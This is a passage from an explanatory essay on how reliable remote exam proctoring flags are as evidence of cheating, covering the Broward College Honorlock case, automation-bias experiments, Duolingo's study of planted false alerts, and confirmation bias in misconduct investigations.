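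On its default settings, Proctorio did not give any of the 30 students a high suspicion level. Ranking the students by suspicion level put one of the six cheaters in the top fifth, about what a random draw would produce. Reviewers who did not know the students' roles caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4 (one sixth divided by one twenty-fourth), but catching one more cheater would have doubled it to 8, so the experiment is far too small to give a reliable estimate. The cheaters were also unusually skilled, and the researchers had asked them to concentrate on technical methods. Several ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, and neither Proctorio nor the reviewers detected it.

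### Adding evidence, and counting it twice

In the invented example, suppose the reviewer finds new evidence about a flagged student that is ten times as likely if the student cheated. For instance, it might turn up for 50 percent of the flagged cheaters and 5 percent of the flagged honest students. That leaves 15 cheaters and about 5 honest students, so the probability of cheating rises to about 76 percent. The odds of cheating rise from 6:19 to 60:19.

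The calculation works only if the new evidence independently corroborates the flag. The Markup's *A network of fake test answer sites is trying to incriminate students* (2022) describes how a mathematics teaching assistant at Princeton University posted a wrong solution online containing a "unique marker", a reference to a theorem unrelated to the answer. A student who had worked alone would be very unlikely to cite that theorem. This evidence comes from what the student wrote, so it does not depend on how anyone interprets a glance. The reviewer would still have to check whether the assignment's rules prohibited looking up solutions.

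At Brown, too, the professor had evidence beyond the scores. Many papers used the same convoluted argument to prove one result, although the standard proof was short and direct. ChatGPT produced the same convoluted argument when he gave it his questions. Because this evidence is about individual papers, it is more useful than any class average for deciding who cheated.

Rewatching the flagged glance, by contrast, adds almost no evidence. Suppose the software flags a student for looking down, and the reviewer opens the video and sees the student looking down. The video shows only the behaviour that caused the flag. Given the flag, the reviewer would expect to see that behaviour whether or not the student was cheating, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability of cheating stays at about 24 percent. A reviewer who treats the video as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 6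 again gets 36 to 19, or 65 percent, and moves from "probably honest" to "probably cheating" by counting the same evidence twice.

Watching the video can catch some of the software's errors. Suppose that 15 of the 95 false flags came from bad lighting or a detection error, and that all 30 true flags came from real glances down. Once the reviewer rules out those 15, 30 cheaters and 80 honest students remain, and the probability that a flagged student cheated rises slightly, to 27 percent. The video can make a bigger difference if it reveals something the flag did not cover. A phone reflected in the student's glasses would be strong evidence of cheating, while permitted scrap paper would count in the student's favour. Honorlock says its live proctors dismiss flags for looking at permitted scrap paper.

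Repetition causes a similar problem. A student who looks down to think will do it throughout the exam, so twelve downward glances are not twelve separate pieces of evidence. After the first few, the rest mostly confirm that the student has the habit. The reviewer has to judge how much more common the whole pattern is among cheaters than among other students, and that ratio is much smaller than twelve 6s multiplied together.

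*The Problems of Panoptic Invigilation Programs as Evidence of Cheating* (Fair, 2023) describes a case that C. Christine Fair investigated for her university's honor council. An instructor had accused a student of cheating because of her eye movements in recordings of about a dozen quizzes. The student often looked up and to her right. When Fair explained that people look away to remember things, the instructor replied that the student had looked away most, and spent the most time on the questions, in the quizzes where she scored lowest. The instructor took this as a sign that the student was searching for answers she didn't know.

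An honest student who was struggling to remember would also be likely to answer slowly and score low. If anything, successful cheating should have raised her scores on those questions. The extra data from the gradebook therefore did little to distinguish cheating from honest difficulty, though it looked like corroboration. Fair argues that honor councils should not find anyone responsible based on gaze alone and should clear students they have already sanctioned on that basis.

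### The Broward College case

In the Broward case, which Kashmir Hill reported for the New York Times in May 2022, the student was penalised, and the only reported evidence against her was where she looked. She was in the final year of a programme that would earn her both a high school diploma and an associate degree. Her biology class had nearly 40 other students, whom she had never met. Her professor taught it entirely online and dealt with students by email.

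Before an exam in February 2022, a student posed for a photo, showed her ID and turned her laptop around to film the whole room. The rules, listed in the course syllabus and an Honorlock menu, prohibited eating, drinking, using a phone, having other people in the room and looking offscreen to read notes, among other things.

The newspaper did not report what triggered Honorlock's red flag, but the 50-second clip shows the student repeatedly looking down, so there is little doubt that the flagged event happened. The newspaper also ran images from the video through Rekognition, the Amazon tool that Honorlock used for face detection. Rekognition returned 99.9 percent confidence that the images showed a face and that the face was sad, and 59 percent confidence that the teenage girl was a man. The software could detect a face reliably, but that was a poor basis for conclusions about the person.

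The professor's email cited the student's looks down and away before answering. This confirmed the event a second time, but the professor did not identify a phone, notes or another person. Looking down before answering is also weak evidence, because a student would look away whether she was thinking or reading notes.

The professor may have had more evidence than the newspaper did, since she had access to the full hour of video and the clip covers less than a minute of it. If she saw anything more incriminating, she did not mention it in the parts of the email the newspaper quoted.

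The email announcing the zero and the referral said that the zero would remain if the college found the student responsible for "academic dishonesty". The professor was now treating the event as suspected cheating, though it was still unclear whether the student had broken a rule. The rule, as the newspaper described it, was against looking offscreen to read notes, so looking offscreen to think would not have broken it. The student made much the same point in her reply: "Looking down does not indicate academic dishonesty."

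At the meeting with the dean, the student explained that she looks down to think. This should not change the probability that she cheated by much. Her explanation fits with the research on looking away, but a student who had cheated could have said the same thing. The newspaper's account mentions no new evidence against her at the meeting. If the numbers in the invented example applied to her case, the probability that she had cheated would still have been about 24 percent.

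On its face, "noncompliance with directions" is a finding that a student broke a rule, which a college can make without proving that anyone cheated. But the college has to identify the direction she didn't follow. If it was the ban on looking offscreen to read notes, the college needed evidence of notes, and the finding is in effect a finding of cheating. If a separate instruction told students to keep their eyes on the screen, the video was enough to show that she broke it. There may have been such an instruction, since the newspaper's list of rules was incomplete.

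The email had made the zero depend on a finding of academic dishonesty, but the zero remained after the finding changed to noncompliance. Honorlock's template, by comparison, gives a 10 percent reduction as an example of a penalty for breaking procedures.

Broward College would not discuss the case, citing student privacy laws. Its spokeswoman said that faculty "exercise their best judgment" about what they see in Honorlock reports. She added that a first warning for dishonesty would appear on a student's record but would not stop them from graduating or transferring credits. The professor did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

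Honorlock's spokeswoman, Tess Mitchell, said the company never definitively identifies cheaters and that the decision belongs to the instructor and the school, "just as it would be in a classroom setting". She added that Honorlock does not see it as its job to tell schools how to respond to a flag. Honorlock did not decide this case, but the comparison with a classroom is less convincing. An invigilator who sees a student looking down can walk over and check the desk, while the Broward professor had only a recording from days earlier that did not settle what the student was looking at.

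Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, put more of the blame on colleges, which he said treat the software "as the word of God". He suggested that schools ask outside experts to review the evidence.

Broward College's *Student Code of Conduct Procedure* now lets instructors impose academic penalties for dishonesty themselves, and students can appeal the grade. Faculty still report cases, but the dean pursues one under the conduct code only if the student has several findings against them or the offence is particularly serious. In a first case like this one, the instructor who interprets the glance may also set the penalty, unless the student appeals.

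The student graduated that May. She told the newspaper that she now tries "to become like a mannequin" during tests. If looking away helps people remember, students who train themselves to stare at the screen may avoid flags but get lower marks.

### When a flag is a good reason to act

Flags are still useful. In the invented example, a flagged student is nearly five times as likely to have cheated as a student picked at random, which is a good reason to open the recording. It may also justify a conversation with the student, if the instructor approaches it as a question. But a 24 percent probability is much too low for a penalty, because the preponderance standard requires cheating to be more likely than not, and at 24 percent the student is about three times as likely to be honest. Lamar University's guide similarly describes frequent off-screen looking as only "worth a quick look".

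Instructors have a much stronger case for acting if the video plainly shows a serious breach, such as another person dictating answers or the student typing a question into a phone. Exam rules usually forbid such behaviour explicitly, and it has few innocent explanations. If it were 300 times more likely in a cheating session than in an honest one, seeing it would raise the probability of cheating from 5 percent to 94 percent without any other evidence.

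A flag for a phone or another person is evidence of cheating only if the reviewer can see the phone or person, rather than infer it from the student's posture. The reviewer must also check that neither the exam's instructions nor the student's disability accommodations allowed what the video shows. At Ohio State University, the misconduct committee does not use Honorlock's AI flags as evidence of cheating, but it accepts recordings and judges them against the conduct code and the stated rules of the course and exam.

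A college can also act on a visible rule violation without claiming that the student cheated. If the rules banned phones and the video shows one on the desk, the college does not need to prove what the student did with it. The penalty should then be for having a phone, and the record should not describe the student as dishonest.

Several weaker signals can together make a strong case, as long as they have separate causes. Suppose a student's browser record shows a visit to an answer site, their microphone picks up someone reading out a question, and their written answer repeats an unusual error from that site. If each signal were six times as likely when a student cheats as when a student doesn't, and the three were independent, the odds of cheating would rise from 1:19 to 216:19, a probability of about 92 percent.

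Three flags on a timeline can all come from one movement. A student who bends down to pick up a pen might set off one flag for looking away, another for being partly out of view and a third for a missing face. The reviewer should count these as one piece of evidence.

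## Do reviewers reject flags that are wrong?

A false flag does little harm if the reviewer recognises it and closes the case. Psychologists have studied how well people catch an automated system's mistakes since the 1990s, at first in simulated cockpits. The most direct evidence on exams comes from a much newer study, in which Duolingo, the language-learning company, planted false cheating alerts in recordings of its English test and counted how many its proctors rejected.

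### Errors of commission and omission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button.

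Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six of the events, and on six others its instructions contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Researchers call these errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the system did not report it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23 percent of them followed all six. These are errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong signal without checking it or despite evidence against it.

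In proctoring, errors of commission are the ones that send honest students to the integrity office.

The aid still helped overall. Across all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses, and those without it averaged 83.7. According to the 1999 abstract, the students without it did better, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of the full set. Proctoring flags could likewise help a university catch more cheating while also leading it to accuse students whom nobody would otherwise have suspected.

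The students guessed that about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors of commission (a correlation of 0.66), and those who believed it gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer (−0.44). Off-loading responsibility is a concern in proctoring because vendors hold the instructor responsible for the decision, while the instructor may assume that the vendor has already checked the flag.

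*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow a signal without looking at readily available evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they know about that evidence and follow the signal anyway. An instructor who upholds a flag without opening the clip shows the weak form. One who sees in the clip that the "second person" is a poster but still refers the student shows the strong form.

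In the flight task, participants could see from the gauge that the instruction was wrong. Many proctoring decisions rest on ambiguous clips, so a reviewer can weigh the evidence fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion. To show that a flag swayed reviewers, researchers have to compare judgments of the same recording with and without the flag.

### When people check less carefully

In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor an automated system less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this. The problem is worse when the system is consistently reliable, because people who rarely catch a mistake have little reason to keep looking for one.

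Instructors who review recordings between teaching and grading have other tasks competing for their attention. They may also find some types of flag more reliable than others. A second-face flag may usually be right that another face appeared, so an instructor could stop checking it. An instructor who has opened fifty "looked away" flags and found nothing may start to dismiss them, even when a student really is reading notes.

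Effort also affects whether people correct AI suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In proctoring, an instructor may accept a flag unchecked to avoid watching the video, or drop the matter to avoid writing a referral report.

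In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of the 560 assessments they made with AI support, or about 7 percent, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, but it appeared to make the experts' errors larger.

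In a second experiment, Skitka tested the obvious remedy of telling people to check. The 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

Crews who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews told they could verify them and 3.31 for crews told they must. The on-screen prompt and the second crew member made no detectable difference, and nothing reduced errors of omission. Even the best-trained group followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation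 bias.

More recent research also supports explaining that a system makes mistakes. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6 percent of those who had not. A university may therefore achieve more by showing instructors examples of false flags than by ordering them to review every flag.

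### Duolingo's planted alerts

Trained proctors review software alerts about sessions of the Duolingo English Test, which people take remotely to prove their level of English. One alert is for "copy-typing", which means typing out text from another source instead of composing an answer. Duolingo's researchers have developed ways to detect it from keystrokes. A proctor may find little evidence in the video, since a person copying from a hidden screen can look much like a person thinking and typing.

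In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) ran two studies of how proctors handle these alerts. In each, they added false copy-typing alerts to 170 clean sessions without telling the proctors. The test takers already had certified scores, so a proctor's mistake could not affect their results. Between the studies, Duolingo revised its guidelines to require visible evidence of copying before a proctor accepted an alert.

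| Proctors' decisions | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| False alerts accepted | 50% | 29% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |
| Genuine alerts accepted | 91% | 87% |

"Genuine" here means that Duolingo's software had raised the alert in the ordinary way. It does not mean that anyone had confirmed the copying.

Belzak and colleagues conclude that the proctors "generally identified and rejected" the false alerts. That overstates the result of the first study, in which the proctors accepted half of the false alerts. But under both sets of guidelines they accepted genuine alerts far more often than false ones, so they were not just guessing.

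The certified scores provide a rough comparison with no alert. Duolingo had found no reason to withhold any of these scores, yet when an alert was attached, proctors accepted that half of the test takers had been copying. This suggests that the alert strongly influenced them. A randomised control group would provide stronger evidence, because a second proctor might have doubted some of these sessions even without an alert. A few of the certified test takers may also have copied without anyone noticing, in which case accepting the planted alert happened to be correct.

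The improvement in the second study is probably real. If each session counts as one decision, each rejection rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 50 to 71 percent. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so the new guidelines may not account for the whole rise. Proctors could have gained experience in the meantime, or the second set of sessions could have been easier to judge.

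Requiring visible evidence is more specific than telling proctors to be careful. A keystroke alert is no longer enough on its own, and the proctor has to find independent evidence in the video. The requirement also gives proctors a clear reason to reject an alert. Belzak and colleagues report signs of confirmation bias among the proctors, which the requirement may also limit.

### Results by nationality

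The proctors' rejection rates differed by the nationality of the test taker. The revised guidelines reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

The rejection rate for Western test takers rose under the revised guidelines, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the rise was statistically significant. The reported p-value is .104, which misses the usual cut-off of .05. If the guidelines had made no difference for this group, a change at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The guidelines may still have helped Western test takers, because dividing 170 sessions by nationality leaves small groups in which only a large change would be significant.

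Differences in how proctors treat genuine alerts would be hard to interpret, because test takers from some countries might copy more often than others. Researchers mostly avoided this problem by planting alerts in sessions that had already passed, so the alerts were unrelated to what the test taker did. If proctors accept more planted alerts for one nationality, honest test takers of that nationality face a greater risk of a wrong decision.

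The cause is harder to identify. Proctors may have stereotypes, or they may have seen more confirmed copying by test takers from certain countries and come to expect it. The recordings might also differ by nationality, for example in lighting or in how often people look down at the keyboard. A university with many international students would have reason to check for the same pattern, whatever the cause.

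### How many honest test takers would this affect?

Belzak and colleagues give the software's false-alert rate as 1 percent. Out of 1,000 honest test takers, then, about 10 would receive a false copy-typing alert. If proctors treated these as they treated the planted ones, the number of honest test takers with an alert upheld would be:

original guidelines: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 5

revised guidelines: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.29 = 2.9, or about 3

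The revised guidelines would spare about 210 honest people in every 100,000. An upheld alert is a proctor's judgment, and the test taker might still keep their score if Duolingo checked further or accepted an appeal.

In this example, the software protects most of the honest students by not flagging 990 of the 1,000. Careful review cannot fully make up for software that flags too many people. If a proctoring product flagged 10 percent of honest students, it would produce 100 false flags. If reviewers upheld 29 percent of those, 29 honest students would be accused, nearly six times as many as under Duolingo's original guidelines.

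The guidelines also lead proctors to reject more genuine alerts. Proctors reject 21 more of every 100 false alerts than before, and 4 more of every 100 genuine ones. If genuine alerts are more than about five times as common as false ones (21 divided by 4), the guidelines add more wrong rejections than correct ones. A university might still prefer them if it considers wrongly accusing one student worse than missing several who cheated.

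### Did the proctors get better, or only stricter?

A proctor who rejected every alert would never uphold a false one, but would also catch nobody. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell two kinds of case apart. The criterion, written c, corresponds to the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the reviewer wants before saying yes.

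Both come from the share of genuine alerts that proctors accept (the hit rate, H) and the share of false alerts that they accept (the false-alarm rate, F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent is in the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.91) is 1.34. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of alert apart. The reviewer leans towards accepting alerts if c is negative and towards rejecting them if c is positive.

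| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guidelines | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.34 | −0.67 |
| Revised guidelines | 0.87 | 0.29 | 1.68 | −0.29 |

On these figures, the proctors became both stricter and better at telling genuine alerts from false ones. If they had only become stricter, with d′ staying at 1.34, and had accepted 29 percent of false alerts, they would have accepted about 78 percent of genuine ones instead of 87 percent. Even under the revised guidelines, c remained below zero, so the proctors still leaned towards accepting alerts.

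The rise in sensitivity is less certain than the rise in strictness. The calculation assumes that the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for genuine and false alerts, which nobody has tested here. It also assumes that every genuine alert was correct, although Belzak and colleagues had no verified answers to check them against.

Suppose instead that 18 percent of the genuine alerts were mistaken, and that proctors rejected these as often as they rejected the planted ones. They would have rejected half of the mistaken alerts under the original guidelines, or 9 percent of all genuine alerts, and 71 percent of them under the revised guidelines, or about 13 percent of all genuine alerts. The study found these same overall rates. The results are therefore compatible with proctors never rejecting a correct alert, and with the stricter rule not causing them to miss any copying.

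That is the most favourable case, and there is no evidence that it is true. If all the genuine alerts were correct, the rule made proctors miss 4 more copiers in every 100. To find out which account is closer to the truth, Duolingo would need sessions in which it knew for certain who had copied.

### Are planted alerts easier to reject than real ones?

The d′ in these studies measures how well proctors distinguish planted alerts from the software's own alerts. Distinguishing honest test takers from copiers may be harder, because whatever misled the software into a false alert might mislead the proctor too. For example, a test taker who has memorised a paragraph may type it at a steady pace with few corrections, much as someone would when copying from a hidden page. An alert planted in an ordinary session isn't triggered by any such resemblance, and the proctor may see the person pausing,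 deleting words and starting again.

For this reason, 71 percent is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the share of real false alerts that the proctors would reject. If it is too high, the estimate of three honest test takers per 1,000 is too low. For instance, if proctors rejected only 40 percent of real false alerts, the estimate would be six per 1,000.

Proctors may reject the software's own false alerts more often than planted ones. Software often produces false alerts in borderline cases, and proctors may discount an alert if they can see that the software's confidence score was low. A planted alert with a very high score would be harder to dismiss. Researchers could test this by mixing planted alerts with real alerts from volunteers they had watched write their own answers.

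Results for copy-typing may not apply to other flags. A proctor can check a missing-face flag in seconds by looking at whether a face is visible. A "looked away" flag, like a copy-typing alert, is harder to settle. Belzak and colleagues call for larger datasets and a broader range of signals.

### Would instructors do better or worse?

No published experiment appears to have given instructors proctoring flags that the researchers knew were false and measured how many the instructors rejected. The closest experiment involved grades. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly labeled the score as coming from AI or from a person, and separately varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

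Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that, in a study of more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they thought AI had given it. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the "grading fairness gap" was 22 percent larger for harsh scores with an AI label. The gap is based on the marks teachers gave after their review, so 22 percent is not the share of teachers who were fooled. The result shows that a label alone can change how far teachers correct an error that hurts a student. Reviewing a grade differs from reviewing a cheating flag, though, because the teacher has the full work to mark and no accusation to make.

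Instructors also make false accusations without any automated signal. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 programming solutions, some written by students and some by AI. They were right 69 percent of the time and had a false positive rate of 22 percent. More experienced staff did better. Seventy percent of participants found the task very time-consuming. A fair test of automation bias in instructors would have to subtract the errors they would make without an automated signal.

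There are reasons to expect instructors to reject more false flags than Duolingo's proctors do. Instructors know what the exam allowed, may know the student's usual work, and can ask the student for an explanation. Referring a student takes time and can be unpleasant, so they have an incentive to dismiss doubtful cases. A much larger share of the flags they see may also be false. Duolingo's proctors accepted about nine in ten of the software's own alerts, so they were used to accepting them, whereas staff at Otago set aside most flagged exams without watching the video.

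Reviewers for the California bar exam also dismissed most of the flags. Yet ExamSoft had told the US Senate that trained invigilators review its recordings and that a second person reviews any discrepancies before the institution receives a report. EFF asked why nearly all the flags were still false if people had already examined them carefully. ExamSoft's reviewers may have been passing on anything unusual and leaving the bar to decide what it meant. An institution that assumed these reviewers had already ruled out innocent explanations would have accused thousands of people.

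Other differences suggest that instructors would do worse. Duolingo's proctors are trained and paid to review alerts and follow written guidelines for a particular test, whereas many instructors review flags a few times a year, between other duties. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020) warn in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* that instructors may put unwarranted faith in red flags or not know how to interpret them. An instructor who is angry about cheating in the class may also accept a flag on weaker evidence than a proctor who has never met the student.

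Some instructors are confident that they would have spotted the cheating on their own. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026) quotes a forum post by an instructor who had run a piece of work through two AI detectors and added that "the cheating jumps off the page even without the detector." That may be true, but someone who has seen a detector's result cannot easily tell what they would have thought without it.

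Training seems to help people resist wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public made an identification and then received advice from an AI system. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched their answer in 3.9 percent of cases and the public in 9.0 percent. The cadets' training and experience did not similarly increase their willingness to follow correct advice. These rates are far below the 29 to 50 percent at Duolingo, but participants had committed to an answer before the AI gave its own, whereas a proctor usually sees the flag first.

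Experts can also give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. Reviewers double count in the same way when they treat a flagged clip as new evidence in addition to the flag.

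People who distrust AI may still check less because of its predictions. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants responded too little to AI predictions, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. Likewise, an instructor who considers proctoring software unreliable could still skip the video when it rates a session High, so scepticism doesn't guarantee careful review.

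### Planting alerts as a routine audit

A university could use Duolingo's method to check its own reviewers. It would plant flags where the software detected nothing, then count how often reviewers uphold them.

The main danger is that a planted flag could start a real case. Duolingo avoided this by using sessions with certified scores, and a university could wait until grades were final. An auditor would also have to intercept the reviewer's decision before it reached the student or the integrity office, and then remove the false flag from the record. Instructors might recognise an old exam, so reviewers from another course or a central office would be easier to test. The university should tell students that it may reuse their recordings, and tell staff that it runs audits but not which flags are planted. Staff who know about the audits may review more carefully, which would benefit students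 but make the measured error rate less typical.

An audit needs more planted flags than one instructor is likely to review. If an instructor rejects seven of ten planted flags, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The 170 used in each Duolingo study are enough to reasonably estimate the rate for a whole department or review team. An auditor comparing two groups of students would need about 350 planted flags in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 71 and 61 percent. At ProctorU's estimate of 3.6 minutes per session, that is 21 hours of review per group.

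If a university audits reviewers with planted false flags alone, a reviewer who dismisses everything gets a perfect score. The audit should include recordings of known cheating, which volunteers could stage, as they did in the Twente experiment. Removing the flags from some of those recordings would also test for errors of omission. The university could then calculate d′ with a verified answer for every session, which Duolingo could not do.

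## How does an early suspicion shape the rest of the investigation?

Accepting a false flag is usually only the start of a case. The reviewer may then search the logs, question the student and write a referral, and during these steps confirmation bias matters more than automation bias. Automation bias concerns trust in the software, while confirmation bias concerns what people do once they suspect someone. A rumour or a surprisingly good mark can trigger confirmation bias as easily as a flag can.

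The two biases can also conflict. An instructor who already suspects a student might see a Low rating and conclude that the software missed something.

### How suspicion spreads through a case

The review screen can encourage confirmation bias before the instructor has formed any opinion. An instructor who opens only flagged sessions never sees how often the other students look down, so twenty downward glances may look damning even if the rest of the class averaged eighteen. Starting a recording at the red mark has a similar effect, because the instructor skips the earlier minutes, in which the student may have moved the same way.

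The instructor then turns to the logs, which record so many ordinary events that someone looking for support will often find some. A long pause before a correct answer could mean that the student was looking it up, and a very quick answer could mean that they knew the question in advance. An instructor who counts both as signs of cheating can't use the log to clear anyone. Any case built on logs carries this risk, including the 2021 accusations at Dartmouth's medical school.

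An instructor who is already convinced that a student cheated may take a denial as evasion, though a bare denial is weak evidence either way. The student's manner can make this worse. *Justice at Risk?* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people found a defendant's statement less credible if he looked away or fidgeted. A student who looks away to think could set off a flag during the exam and then seem dishonest when explaining it.

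Psychologists call this build-up the "bias snowball effect". In experiments that De Beuf and colleagues describe, people who knew about incriminating DNA evidence rated a later eyewitness identification as stronger. Similarly, a flag can make a pause in the log look suspicious, and the pause can make the student's denial less believable. The flag has then influenced how the instructor reads the pause and the denial, even though the three seem to be separate pieces of evidence.

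Suspicion can change what witnesses say. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* cites a study in which witnesses withdrew their support for an innocent suspect's alibi after learning that he had confessed. A student's flatmate might likewise become less sure that she was alone during the exam after hearing that "the software caught her."

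### Experiments on people who already had an answer in mind

The best-known experiment on experts uses a notorious mistake, in which the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing to an innocent man and several other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at some point in the following year without knowing when.

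For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then handed each expert their own old pair, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a judgment. The experts were told to ignore the background and consider only the prints. One still called the pair a match, three called it a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

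The study tested only five experts, and nobody re-tested them without the misleading story. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners sometimes change their decisions even under conditions designed to minimise bias. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) put the rate at about 10 percent. If each of the five had a 10 percent chance of changing their mind anyway, at least four would do so about once in 2,000 experiments, so ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation unless these prints were much harder than usual. But the story was unusually strong, and it pushed the experts towards clearing a suspect, whereas a flag pushes a reviewer towards accusing a student.

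Milder suggestions have smaller effects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) summarises a later experiment in which examiners heard that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments, not far above the usual 10 percent. In another experiment, researchers shuffled the ranked list of possible matches from a fingerprint database. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match. An instructor who works down a list sorted by suspicion score is in a similar position.

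In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases, with assessments and triage advice from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical of advice that didn't match.

People with good grounds for a diagnosis can reasonably doubt a system that disagrees, but they may end up checking the software only when it contradicts them. An instructor might open the clip and spot the mistake when the software wrongly flags a student they trust, but accept the same mistake about a student they already suspected.

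Results from experiments published in 2025 are more mixed. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a surveillance image of a criminal's face with three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found. All of the candidates were presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate's face had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the criminal's, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.20 for the face with the lowest score. However, the scores did not affect whom they identified as the criminal.

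In the other task, the faces came with random biographical details. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51 percent chose the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, about twice as many as chose either of the others. The effects of scores and biographies are hard to compare because the two tasks also showed faces of different races, and most participants did badly on an attention check. Still, an integrity office might worry more about bias from a note that the student has had a previous warning than from a High rating.

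Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short videos resembling security footage, each followed by a photo of a face. Before some of the photos, participants read that someone exceptionally good at recognising faces had already judged whether the photo showed the person in the video. When it showed the wrong person, participants were right 79 percent of the time without a statement and 76 percent after a false "match" statement, a difference that could easily be chance. False "no match" statements had a clearer effect, leading people to miss more matches and reducing accuracy from 82 to 76 percent when the photo showed the right person.

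De Beuf and colleagues came closest to testing a suspicion score. Across three experiments, 679 students and members of the public in Belgium and the Netherlands read about an assault with inconclusive evidence and a defendant who denied it. Some also read that he had a low or high risk of reoffending, which has no bearing on whether he committed this crime. The risk label did not affect the proportion of guilty verdicts or participants' ratings of the evidence. But participants found the denial more credible from a low-risk defendant than from a high-risk one or one with no label. A Low suspicion score might similarly make a student's denial more credible, even if a High one does no measurable harm.

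These results don't overturn the older research. Curley and colleagues cite a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing an influence of confirmation bias. But the new results may show that a suggestion can change how people see evidence without changing their final decision, so a flagged student won't necessarily be found guilty.

### The four-minute exam

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, published a summary of case CS022305 in February 2023 (*Academic misconduct*). The investigators had good reason to be suspicious at the start. Log-in records showed that a student had completed an online exam in less than four minutes. Students could choose when to start within a set window, and some who started early had shared information about the questions in a WhatsApp group.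 Other students with very short times admitted that they had received this information.

Two investigating officers questioned the student in an online meeting, with the student's personal tutor present. The student said that academic staff had allowed them to paste text from other documents into the answer boxes, and that they had drafted answers to questions they thought might come up, then quickly adapted them during the exam. They also denied being in a WhatsApp group with their classmates, and the tutor confirmed that the student did not mix with the others.

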